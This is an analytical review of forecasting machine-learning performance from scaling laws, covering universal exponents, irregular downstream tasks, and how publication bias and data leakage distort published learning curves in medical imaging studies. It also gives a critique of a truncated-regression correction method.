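Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all have the same exponents for loss. In their account, one part of the reducible loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time, another as the inverse of the network's width, and a third as the inverse of its depth. Data and architecture change the multipliers but not the exponents. If this is right, τ_b is close to zero for loss, and an analyst can safely use a common exponent with a separate level for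 each family.

Some controlled experiments support this. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained models on three collections of web text and varied the number of training tokens per parameter from 20 to 640. The exponent relating reducible loss to compute stayed about the same, while the multiplier changed. But one team trained all these models with one recipe, so the results provide little evidence about differences between teams.

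The large differences that Choshen and colleagues found also do not establish that the true exponents differ, because fitted exponents can differ even when the true ones do not. For example, Mlodozeniec and Frei's alternative fits matched the same data with very different coefficients.

Differences in tuning add another kind of false variation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) varied the hyperparameters, or settings chosen before training such as the learning rate, of models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. With only 4 or 16 configurations at each scale, it could not estimate a reliable scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and an accurate law required 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. Only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1%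 at 134 million.

Light tuning will therefore hurt a team's smallest models the most and probably make its fitted curve too steep. An analyst who has recorded each team's tuning effort can include it in the random-effects model as a predictor of the exponent. τ_b will then more closely reflect real differences between families.

Some evidence suggests that language-model loss has a common exponent, but it is far from conclusive. A sensible first step is to fit a model that lets the exponent vary and see how small τ_b is. Downstream tasks are harder to model because some have no stable exponent.

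### Downstream tasks without a curve

Gadre and colleagues predicted downstream performance in two steps. They first predicted a model's loss L from its training compute and its number of tokens per parameter, then converted the loss into an average error rate with

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are parameters that they estimated from smaller models. They tested the method on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using about a twentieth of the compute that such a model needs. The table gives the relative errors of their predictions for three of these models, which differ in their training data.

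| Training data | Average over 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | OpenBook QA (science questions) | HellaSwag (choosing an ending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The average is easier to predict because the errors on individual tasks partly cancel, but its prediction was still somewhat fragile. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second step, the error for the RedPajama model rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

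Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from 46 because at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored ten percentage points above chance on each. This is a reasonable way to avoid measuring noise, and they report that adding tasks near chance did not overturn their result. But it favours tasks that small models can already do, which are presumably the easiest to extrapolate.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%) and sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregular behaviour.

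| Behaviour | What happens as the models' loss improves |
|---|---|
| Predictable (18 tasks) | Performance follows a straight line after a simple transformation |
| Inverse | Performance gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Performance changes direction |
| Noisy | Performance improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | Performance shows no clear trend |
| Breakthrough | Performance stays flat and then rises sharply |

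One reason for this irregularity is how multiple-choice tests are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) explains that a model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the correct answer and to a few specific wrong ones. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how all of these probabilities change with scale.

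Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss affected comparisons between models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 appeared much better at a given loss when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which group appeared better.

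Changing the experimental setup could change the type of curve. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks shared by Gadre's project and a separate one by Magnusson and others, and highlighted three tasks with different trends. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in Magnusson's. The number of answer choices for that test differed between the projects, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared trendless in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. On MMLU, a broad exam, performance improved in both projects, but the amount of noise and the shape of the trend differed.

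So some of the irregularity comes from measurement. A mistake can also look like an irregular trend. Lourie and colleagues excluded another shared task, SIQA, because the testing software that Gadre's team used listed the wrong answers as correct.

The 39% figure is a poor estimate of how many tasks scale predictably. It comes from one project's tests of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the analysis as a whole relies on data from only two projects. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects' data may share unknown biases, and that better techniques might make downstream scaling more reliable. Many of the 46 tasks were also very hard for such small models, and a task that shows no trend at these sizes could well show a clear one in larger models.

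Gadre's team does not appear to have replied directly, but the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Gadre and colleagues claimed only that the average across tasks is predictable. They described individual tasks as much noisier and left them to future work. Later results are somewhat more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy scales predictably when the formula relates it directly to training compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same capabilities. However, the training data differ in the comparisons between C4 and RedPajama, and they will nearly always differ in a collection of published results from different teams.

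Irregular tasks are a problem for the random-effects model because they have no meaningful exponent. Dropping them gives a distribution of exponents that applies only to tasks that scale predictably. It is better to report both the chance that a new task follows the curve and the prediction interval if it does.

### Repeated fits of the same curve

Different people get different exponents even on the same task. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) measured this with 127 students in a graduate class. Each student followed the same protocol on three of 18 datasets, which were tables of up to about 54,000 rows on subjects such as credit risk and house prices. Together they trained 11,536 models, using older methods such as decision trees and linear regression, and fitted 1,648 learning curves.

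Ding fixed the random seed, so students who made the same choices should have got identical results. At least five students tried each of 71 combinations of dataset and method, and their results were identical in 13 of them. Across all 71, the standard deviation of the exponent averaged 14% of its mean. Much of this spread comes from steps the protocol left open, such as how to handle missing values. In ten combinations the spread was 30% or more, which Ding thinks is more consistent with programming mistakes.

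For an exponent of 0.10, a spread of 14% is a standard deviation of 0.014, which is smaller than the 0.038 between tasks in the five-task example but large enough to matter. When several teams have studied each task, the random-effects model should include a separate term for the team, or it will count differences between teams as differences between tasks. It is unclear how large that term should be for the literature on language models. Published studies differ in many more ways than Ding's protocol allowed, so 14% may be too low, although professional researchers probably make fewer mistakes than students.

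The study also compared using one exponent for all datasets with using a separate exponent for each. For five of the six methods, using a single exponent lowered the proportion of variance explained by at most 0.011. But separate exponents still scored better for every method on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, so the differences between datasets were real.

The close fit of the common exponent is weak evidence that it is correct. Ding simulated datasets with different exponents, and a common exponent fitted them about as well. Each dataset still had its own fitted level and limit, which can compensate for an error in the exponent, but only within the observed range.

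In a harder test, Ding estimated the common exponent without one dataset and applied it to that dataset, refitting only the level and limit. This worked well for three methods, less well for a fourth, and badly for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. But the held-out data covered the same kind of range as before, so even success in this test is weak evidence about a thousandfold extrapolation.

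### Sharing information between curves

The random-effects model above assumes that every task follows a power law. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption with a hierarchical Gaussian process, a statistical model of curves that does not require a particular formula. It treats each learning curve as a variation on a shared average curve and uses data from related curves to estimate each one. Related curves might come, for example, from small language models with the same width but different numbers of layers.

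The method can predict the whole curve for a model size that nobody has trained. Schram and colleagues repeat the prediction many times and fit a scaling law to the observed and predicted curves each time, which gives a range of plausible laws. The method did better than competing methods on three datasets of up to 30 curves. But those datasets are much more uniform than a collection of published studies, and the scaling laws covered only a hundredfold range of compute.

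Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, train a neural network to predict how other networks will improve. Its training data include 9,504 accuracy curves from open models on 66 downstream tasks. On new training runs, its accuracy predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted separately to each task. The S-shaped curves had the advantage of using each model's true future loss.

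Hu and colleagues also left 13 of the 66 tasks out of the network's training data, and it still predicted them better than S-shaped curves fitted to those same tasks. This is good evidence that tasks share information that a simple formula doesn't capture. The network's uncertainty estimates were nearly right too. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

Hu and colleagues have tested the method only on classification tasks and on models of up to 12 billion parameters. The method also needs accuracy scores from early in the target model's training, and their tests used scores from the first 20% of each run. An outside forecaster who wants to predict next year's frontier models lacks these scores, which a developer has partway through a training run.

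## How selective publication changes the shape of the curve

Random effects allow for differences between tasks, but the analyst can still fit only the published scores. If weak scores are missing, the fitted curve can be too high, too flat or too steep, and can even slope the wrong way. The best-documented case comes from studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders.

### Accuracy that falls as studies grow

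More training data should make a classifier better, or at least no worse, and that is roughly what happens within a single large dataset. *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes* (2024) predicted people's characteristics from brain scans, and accuracy mostly rose with the number of participants until it levelled off at about 2,000.

Comparisons between published studies show the opposite, with accuracy tending to fall as sample size grows. *Single subject prediction of brain disorders in neuroimaging* (Arbabshirani, Plis and colleagues, 2017) reviewed over 200 studies that used brain scans to tell patients from healthy people. The median study had 88 participants. The review found this pattern for schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease, depression, autism and several other conditions, but did not report how strong it was.

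In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) examined how reported accuracy varied with sample size across 55 autism studies, which had a median of 80 participants. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size alone accounts for 49% of the variance in accuracy. The correlation was −0.64 among the 41 brain-imaging studies and −0.90 among nine studies that used neither brain scans nor motion tracking.

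The pattern also appears in studies of speech. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021), in *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, plotted accuracy against sample size for 51 published classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment from speech recordings. Accuracy fell as sample size grew, both for the Alzheimer's classifiers and for the others.

Some of these correlations are less reliable than they look. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* (2021) reports a correlation of −0.32 across all its studies, but the correlation within single disorders ranges from −0.42 for autism to 0.02 for schizophrenia. Differences between disorders may explain part of the pooled trend. They cannot affect the result from Vabalas and colleagues, which covers only autism.

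Progress in methods has the opposite effect on the curve. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) combined 478 studies of Alzheimer's disease and its early stages from six reviews. Studies with larger samples again reported lower accuracy, but at large sample sizes, later studies did better than earlier ones. Because samples have also grown over time, accuracy would probably fall more steeply with sample size if methods had not improved.

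### The average of the scores that get published

Accuracy scores from small studies are noisy. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* (Schnack and Kahn, 2016) gives the standard deviation of a measured accuracy as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of people tested. If the true accuracy is 80%, a study of 50 people will usually measure between 69% and 91%. For 100 people, *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2018) puts the error at about ±10 percentage points.

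Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) showed in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* how much noise alone can change measured accuracy. They had brain scans from 1,868 people, half of them with depression, and a classifier trained and tested on the full set reached 61% accuracy. To imitate small studies, they drew 1,000 random samples at every size from 4 to 150 people and trained a classifier on each. With 20 people, accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%, and 13% of the samples reached at least 70%. With 100 people, accuracy ranged from 35% to 81%, and only 2% of the samples reached 70%.

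The errors in measured accuracy came mainly from small test sets. Flint and colleagues found that small training sets caused no systematic error when every classifier was tested on the same 300 people. But when they kept one classifier and varied only the test set, accuracies on test sets of 20 people ranged from 35% to 95%.

These errors go both ways, so noise can't explain the downward trend without some process that removes the low scores. Suppose that teams publish only scores above a selection threshold T. If the noise follows a bell curve, then

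published mean = μ + σ × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), with z = (T − μ)/σ

Here μ is the true accuracy at a given sample size, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The value z is the distance from the true accuracy up to the threshold, in standard deviations. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of z, so 1 − Φ(z) is the share of results that teams publish.

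On the standard scale, the average of the scores above z is the integral of u × φ(u) from z upwards, divided by the share of scores above z. The slope of φ(u) is −u × φ(u), so the integral is φ(z). Multiplying the average by σ and adding μ converts it back to accuracy and gives the formula.

Suppose that in an invented field, the true accuracy with n examples is 0.80 − n^(−0.5), the measurement noise is normal with standard deviation σ = 0.5/√n, and only results above 0.75 are published. With 25 examples, the true accuracy is 0.60 and σ is 0.10, so the publication threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The mean published accuracy is then 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.1295/0.0668, or 0.794, where 0.1295 is the standard normal density at 1.5 and 0.0668 is the probability that a result exceeds the threshold.

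| Examples | True accuracy | σ | z | Share published | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.100 | 1.5 | 7% | 0.794 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.050 | 1.0 | 16% | 0.776 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0 | 50% | 0.770 |
| 2,500 | 0.78 | 0.010 | −3.0 | nearly 100% | 0.780 |

True accuracy rises by 15 points between 25 and 400 examples, but the published mean falls by more than two points. This is because selection adds 19 points to the mean at 25 examples and only two at 400, a drop larger than the real improvement.

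An analyst who fits a straight line in log n through the first three published means will predict an accuracy of about 0.74 at 10,000 examples, when the true value is 0.79. Including the fourth mean raises the prediction only to 0.77. Relying on the published literature therefore leads the analyst to greatly overestimate accuracy in small studies and to underestimate the accuracy that more data would achieve.

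The published mean is lowest at a little under 500 examples and then rises. In a field like this one, where most studies have around 80 participants, hardly anyone would see the rise. The small studies would also seem to agree more than they should. At 25 examples, the published scores have a standard deviation of 0.039, compared with 0.10 for all the scores that teams obtained.

Saidi and colleagues let the publication threshold vary with sample size (n), which is sensible because a referee may well accept a lower score from a larger study. A threshold that falls as n rises makes the published decline steeper. Saidi and colleagues also use truncated regression to correct the distortion, based on the known relationship between noise and n.

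### Do score thresholds exist?

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Researchers often call a model "good" or "excellent" when its AUC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The study found more values than expected just above those thresholds and fewer than expected just below them.

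A pile-up can arise because teams shelve results that fall short or because they re-analyse their data until the score passes. White and colleagues found a similar pattern in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results. This suggests that much of the problem arises before a journal makes any decision, and re-analysis is a plausible cause.

Suppose that in the example above, every team with a score below 0.75 adjusts its analysis until it gets exactly 0.75 and then publishes. The published means become 0.753, 0.754, 0.760 and 0.780. This curve is far too flat, but it still rises at every step, so this kind of re-analysis cannot explain the decline by itself unless small studies overshoot the threshold by more than large ones.

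### Other rules for what gets published

A fixed threshold is only one possible rule. Scaling research probably has others, and they don't all bend the curve the same way.

| Teams publish only | Level | Slope | Apparent regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above a fixed threshold | Too high at small scale | Too flat, or negative | Too little scatter at small scale |
| Scores that beat the record | Too high | Too steep if scale grows over time, too flat if it does not | Steady progress, even if there is none |
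| Steep slopes | Too low at small scale, too high at large scale | Too steep | Exponents look too similar |
| Clean power laws | Little change | Unchanged or too steep | Much too high |

The record rule is common in research on new methods. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* (2015) complains that editors and referees reject sound studies because their new methods are not vastly better than existing ones. A company that announced only record-breaking models would be applying the same rule.

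Suppose 100 teams test models one after another. Each model has a true accuracy of 0.75, measured with noise of 0.02, and each team publishes only if its score beats the best published one. On average, about five teams will publish, and the highest published score will be about 0.80. If the models grew over this period, a plot of the published results would show accuracy rising steadily with size, even though size had no effect.

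Real gains that are large compared with the noise would mostly hide this effect, but gains in medical imaging are often small. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. In five, the gap between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10% was smaller than the evaluation noise.

If a model's scale is unrelated to when it arrives, publishing only results that set a record flattens the slope. A small model that arrives late can be published only if it gets a very lucky score, so small and large models end up with similar published results.

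Selection for steep slopes affects studies that measure a whole curve. A team that finds scale barely helps may decide it has nothing to report. If the true exponent is 0.10, the standard error is 0.04, and only estimates above 0.10 are published, the truncated-mean formula gives a published average of 0.132. A forecast based on that average would predict that 40% of the reducible error remains after a thousandfold scale-up, when the correct figure is 50%. The published exponents would also have a standard deviation of only 0.024, so their agreement would be misleading.

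If the exponents truly differ between tasks, selective publication favors tasks that scale well. The published exponents may then be correct for those tasks but too high for a new one.

Selection for clean power laws is harder to detect because it can leave the average slope correct. If teams drop curves with a lot of scatter around the line, the average slope stays correct at least when the noise follows a bell curve, because the scatter in a straight-line fit is then independent of the error in its slope. But many teams judge a fit by R², the share of variation that the line explains. A steeper line has a higher R² for the same scatter, so an R² cut-off also favours steep slopes.

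A bigger danger is that teams leave out curves that bend. If researchers had written up only the 18 of 46 downstream tasks on which Lourie, Hu and Cho found smooth scaling, the literature would make downstream performance look entirely predictable. Forecasts based on it would be too confident, and also too optimistic if the missing curves had levelled off.

### Leakage and overfitting

Like selective publication, using test data to choose features and settings could make measured accuracy fall with sample size, even if no results are hidden. Vabalas and colleagues gave classifiers 50 features of pure random noise, so an unbiased test should give 50% accuracy. They chose the best features and settings using all the data, then split it into training and test sets. Measured accuracy was well above 50%, especially in small samples, and some inflation remained even with 1,000 examples. The inflation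 disappeared when they kept the test data out of every step.

Choosing features on the full data caused most of the bias. This is a serious problem for the brain-imaging literature, because Arbabshirani and colleagues noted that most of the studies they surveyed chose features this way. Vabalas and colleagues also tested data with a real pattern in it. Without leakage, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77%. With leakage, accuracy did not follow a normal learning curve and often reached 100% with fewer than 60 examples.

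Such mistakes are still common. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (2026) found that researchers often chose features before splitting the data. *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS* (2026), a review of autism diagnosis from brain signals, found several studies that may have put recordings from the same person in both the training and test sets.

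Some kinds of leakage would not create a downward slope, though. One of the eight types that Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish is the use of a feature that reveals the answer, such as a patient's blood-pressure medication in a model that predicts high blood pressure. That would inflate accuracy in a study of any size. Leakage through feature selection fits the observed slope much better because it exploits chance patterns, which are strongest in small samples.

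Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little overfitting from repeated use of a test set. They analysed 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants could see their scores on a public test set as they worked, while a private test set decided the final ranking. The two scores matched closely in nearly all the contests. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

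This is good evidence that repeated testing does little harm when the test set is large and the organisers control the data, but it is much weaker evidence about small medical studies. Roelofs and colleagues found exceptions, including a contest with a public test set of 90 examples and one whose roughly 4,000 test recordings came from only seven people. Both resemble the brain-disorder literature more than a typical contest does. Leakage that affects the public and private sets equally would also go undetected in these contests.

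### Harder patients in larger studies

Schnack and Kahn suggest that the high scores of small studies can be genuine. In published schizophrenia research based on brain scans, small studies reach 90% accuracy or more, while the best accuracy drops below 70% once there are more than 150 people per group. A small study can recruit similar patients from one area, but a large study has to relax its criteria and may include patients whose illness affects different parts of the brain.

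They model this with an effect size d, the gap between the classifier's average outputs for patients and healthy people, divided by the spread within each group. Accuracy is Φ(d/2), so a d of 2 gives 84%. If a study mixes two kinds of patients who share a fraction f of the features that reveal the illness, d shrinks by a factor of

√((1 + f)/2)

With no shared features, accuracy falls from 84% to 76%. With f at 0.6, it falls only to 81%.

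The curve Schnack and Kahn draw through the published results assumes f is zero, which seems extreme. When they compared training samples with independent test samples in three studies, they estimated overlaps of about 0.6 to 0.95. They did not formally fit the curve, and they name publication bias as another likely cause.

Their best supporting evidence is that when researchers tested the classifiers on new patients, accuracy fell by more than ten points in two smaller studies but by only one point in a study with 120 people per group. But selection and leakage could produce the same pattern, since lucky or inflated scores fall on new data. They also argue that accuracy holds up in large studies of Alzheimer's disease because doctors can define the illness more precisely. Varoquaux and Cheplygina's larger collection does not clearly support this, although it also includes milder impairment.

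In the experiment by Flint and colleagues, all the samples came from the same pool of patients, and small samples still produced scores of up to 95%. This favours noise and selection as explanations. It shows that very high scores can occur without differences in patients between studies, but it does not rule out that such differences also matter. All three causes probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does.

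A forecaster needs to know how much of the decline in scores from small to large studies each cause explains. Selection and leakage make the small studies' scores too high. If the patients differ, those scores may be right for the people tested, and the analyst needs a variable for the mix of patients. In that case, a correction that attributes the whole decline to selection would underestimate the accuracy of small studies and overestimate the benefit of more data.

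## Recovering a learning curve with truncated regression

If selection and overfitting inflate small studies' scores, an analyst has to remove both effects to see the underlying learning curve. Saidi and colleagues developed a method for this, which they posted as a preprint in May 2024 and published in the journal *Patterns* in 2025. It needs only the accuracy and sample size of each published study.

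### The model

Before any selection, a team with n examples gets the accuracy

y*(n) = A + αn^β + ζn^(−0.5) + noise

The first two terms are the true learning curve. The third is the average inflation from overfitting to the test set, and ζ (zeta) sets its size. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation c/√n. The team publishes only if y*(n) reaches a threshold γ(n), which falls as n grows.

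The square root in the overfitting term comes from research on reused test data. A team that reuses its test set t times can inflate its score by an amount proportional to √(t/n). Saidi and colleagues use one ζ for a whole field, which assumes every team reuses its test set equally often. But a team that tries 100 versions of its classifier could have five times the ζ of a team that tries four.

Selection then raises the average published score further, by the truncated-mean formula of the previous section:

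published mean = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + (c/√n) × ψ(n)

Here ψ(n) is the number of standard deviations by which selection lifts the average. Selection also narrows the spread:

published variance = (c²/n) × (1 + zψ − ψ²)

where z is again the distance up to the threshold in standard deviations. If teams publish half their results, z is 0, ψ is 0.80, and the published scores have only 60% of the original standard deviation. This narrowing helps to distinguish a field that hides its failures from one that is really that accurate.

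### The fitting procedure

The procedure has five steps.

1. Sort the studies by sample size and slide a window along them that covers two neighbouring sample sizes at a time. The lowest score in each window is the estimated threshold.
2. For a candidate set of the five parameters, calculate the published mean and variance that the model implies at each sample size.
3. Add up the squared differences between the implied and observed means, and separately between the implied and observed variances.
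4. Search for parameters that make both sums small, using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly recombines and mutates them.
5. Bootstrap the fit with 10,000 resamples to get confidence intervals.

The search stays within fixed ranges.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | Limiting performance | 0.5 to 1 |
| α | Size of the shortfall from the limit | −2 to −0.5 |
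| β | Exponent of the learning curve | −1 to 0 |
| ζ | Overfitting | 0 to 1 |
| c | Noise | above 0, up to 0.5 |

The range for α rules out a flat learning curve unless β is close to zero, so the fitted curve will nearly always show performance improving with more data.

A genetic algorithm with two goals returns a set of solutions, some of which fit the means better and others the variances. Saidi and colleagues choose among these solutions by how well they match the means. Taken literally, that rule picks the solution that best matches the means even if it fits the variances poorly, which wastes much of the information in the spread.

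The bootstrap in the last step also can't produce a threshold lower than the original estimate, because a resample never contains a score lower than the lowest one in the data. But the true threshold is always at or below the lowest published score.

### Tests on simulated data

The first experiment generates scores from the model itself, with 100 teams at each sample size between 20 and 1,000 examples. The method uses only the scores above the threshold. The main paper shows two sets of parameters, and a supplement adds five more. The table gives the average scores before selection for the two sets in the main paper, calculated from the published parameters.

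| Examples | First problem: true accuracy | With overfitting | Second problem: true accuracy | With overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.653 | 0.753 | 0.614 | 0.804 |
| 100 | 0.743 | 0.788 | 0.696 | 0.781 |
| 1,000 | 0.773 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.762 |

In the first problem, overfitting flattens the curve at larger sample sizes, and only selection can make it fall substantially. In the second, overfitting alone is enough to reverse the curve's direction. In both problems, the estimated curves closely matched the true ones.

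That result is reassuring about the algorithm, but the simulated data satisfied every assumption of the model. In the second, harder experiment, twenty simulated teams chose features using all their data, trained a classifier on 70% of it, tested it on the other 30%, and reported only scores above a threshold. To get the true curve for comparison, Saidi and colleagues trained classifiers without this leakage or selection and averaged 100 repetitions. The estimated curves again came close to the true one.

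This is better evidence, since the overfitting comes from an actual mistake and not from a formula. The method also worked even though the noise was larger than the search allows. A classifier with 80% accuracy, tested on 30% of the data, has sampling noise of about 0.73/√n, while c can't exceed 0.5 in the search.

Still, the simulated classifiers had only ten features to choose from. Brain scans can supply thousands, which leaves far more room for chance patterns. Each simulated field also had one underlying task, and many teams worked at each sample size.

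### Estimates for real fields

The third experiment uses published reviews of classifiers that separate patients from healthy people. Saidi and colleagues looked for later studies with large samples to check three of their seven estimates.

| Disorder and type of data | Estimated limit | 95% interval | Later large study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, brain scans | 0.88 | 0.84–0.96 | 0.91 |
| Schizophrenia, brain scans | 0.73 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.80 |
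| Autism, brain scans | 0.87 | 0.80–0.93 | 0.75 |
| Autism, several types of data | 0.72 | 0.65–0.77 | – |
| ADHD, brain scans | 0.59 | 0.50–0.68 | – |
| Alzheimer's, speech | 0.79 | 0.75–0.83 | – |
| Other cognitive impairment, speech | 0.76 | 0.71–0.86 | – |

Two of the three later results are inside their intervals, but both are above the best estimate of the limit, which is supposed to be a ceiling. Better methods may explain this, because the estimated limit applies only to the classifiers in the reviews.

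The Alzheimer's comparison is less impressive than its listed sample size of 85,721 suggests. The project used that many brain scans in total, mostly to train a classifier to predict sex. The researchers then adapted that classifier to Alzheimer's disease with 6,857 scans from 1,078 people. The adapted classifier was 90.9% accurate at hospitals left out of the training, and between 91.1% and 94.5% accurate on three independent datasets. All four figures fall inside the interval, but the interval is 12 percentage points wide, so a result could easily fall inside it.

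For schizophrenia, whether the published result falls inside the interval of 70% to 81% depends on which of two accuracies is used. Yan, Calhoun and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating schizophrenia using recurrent neural network applied on time courses*, analysed scans from 558 patients and 542 healthy people at seven sites. Accuracy was 80.2%, inside the interval, when they tested on a site left out of the training. It was 83.2%, above the interval, when they pooled the sites and split the people at random.

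The pooled figure is probably closer to what most of the reviewed studies measured, because a small study at one hospital can't hold out a separate hospital for testing. The stricter test is a better guide to performance in a new clinic. Yan and colleagues also used the same recruitment criteria and similar scanning protocols at every site, so their patients may have been easier to classify than those in a typical large study.

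The clear miss is autism, where the later study, *Deep Learning Approach for Classification and Interpretation of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, reached 74.82% with 1,026 people, five points below the bottom of the interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the later model could be improved, which is possible because one study rarely finds the best classifier for its data.

But earlier models that several teams tested on the same dataset, ABIDE-1, scored 70.2%, 70.3% and 74.5%, so an expected limit of 87% starts to look too high.

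The other autism estimate supports the same conclusion. It is based on the studies collected by Vabalas and colleagues, about three-quarters of which use brain imaging, and it puts the limit at 0.72. The later result of 0.75 is well within this estimate's interval, which does not overlap the first one. So the estimated limit for autism changes by 15 points depending on which review the studies come from.

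*Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (2024) is evidence to the contrary, reporting 98.2% accuracy on a preprocessed version of ABIDE. If this holds up, there was plenty of room for improvement, and even the interval of 0.80 to 0.93 was too low. But a jump of more than 20 points on much-studied data needs a check for leakage, and it would be circular to validate a correction for inflated scores with a score that may itself be inflated. More likely, the correction left the autism limit too high.

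A simple baseline for the three checks is the uncorrected average of the four largest brain-scan studies in each review, which is 0.85 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.72 for schizophrenia and 0.82 for autism. These averages miss the later results by about seven points on average, and so do the corrected limits. Averaging the three or five largest studies gives nearly the same error. Three cases can't settle which approach is better, but these checks on real data don't show that the correction beats averaging the largest studies.

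### Separating learning from overfitting

Even a perfect search can't recover the learning curve if two different curves imply the same published scores. The formula allows this when β = −0.5. The average score before selection is then

A + αn^(−0.5) + ζn^(−0.5) = A + (α + ζ)n^(−0.5)

and α and ζ appear only as a sum. Consider a field with α = −0.5 and ζ = 0.7, and another with α = −0.8 and ζ = 1.0. The sum is 0.2 in both, so with the same limit, noise and threshold, both fields publish scores with exactly the same distribution at every sample size. Yet with 25 examples, the true accuracy is 10 points below the limit in the first field and 16 points below it in the second. No number of published studies could tell them apart, and neither could the unpublished ones.

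Despite this problem, we can still recover the limit A, because both terms vanish as n grows, but we can't recover the accuracy at realistic sample sizes, which a hospital with 200 patients would want to know.

Saidi and colleagues prove an identifiability result, meaning that enough data would determine the answer, and it is compatible with this example. They first show that an analyst can recover the mean and variance of the scores before selection at each sample size without knowing the threshold, because selection removes everything on one side of a single cut-off. Halving the allowed error requires roughly four times as many published scores, and the number required also grows as teams publish a smaller share of their results.

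The mean that truncated regression recovers still includes overfitting. The second part of the method therefore has to separate αn^β from ζn^(−0.5), and it assumes that β is bounded away from −0.5. Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not enforce this condition.

In practice, β only has to be near −0.5 to cause difficulty. The paper's second simulated problem has β = −0.57, but a curve with β = −0.5, A = 0.757 and α + ζ = 0.218 reproduces its average unselected scores to within 0.2 percentage points from 20 to 1,000 examples. With 100 teams at n = 100, chance alone moves the average by about 0.4 points. Within the permitted ranges for α and ζ, the alternative curve puts the true accuracy at 20 examples anywhere from 58% to 65%. Separating the two effects therefore depends largely on those ranges, which the analyst chose in advance.

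The limit is also hard to estimate when learning is slow, even if the true accuracy is known at two sample sizes. Suppose it is 0.66 with 50 examples and 0.76 with 400. An exponent of −0.5 gives a limit of 0.81, and an exponent of −0.2 gives 0.95. Yet the two curves differ by less than one percentage point between 50 and 400 examples, and by only about 1.3 points at 1,026. It is therefore much fairer to compare a later study of 1,026 examples with the curve's value at that size than with the limit.

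### A sharp threshold and very few studies

The estimator needs the mean and variance of published scores at each sample size. In the first simulation, these came from 100 teams. The autism brain-scan estimate rests on 17 studies with 16 different sample sizes. Fifteen of those sizes have only one study, so their sample variance can't be calculated. The same is true of 20 of the 25 sample sizes for Alzheimer's disease.

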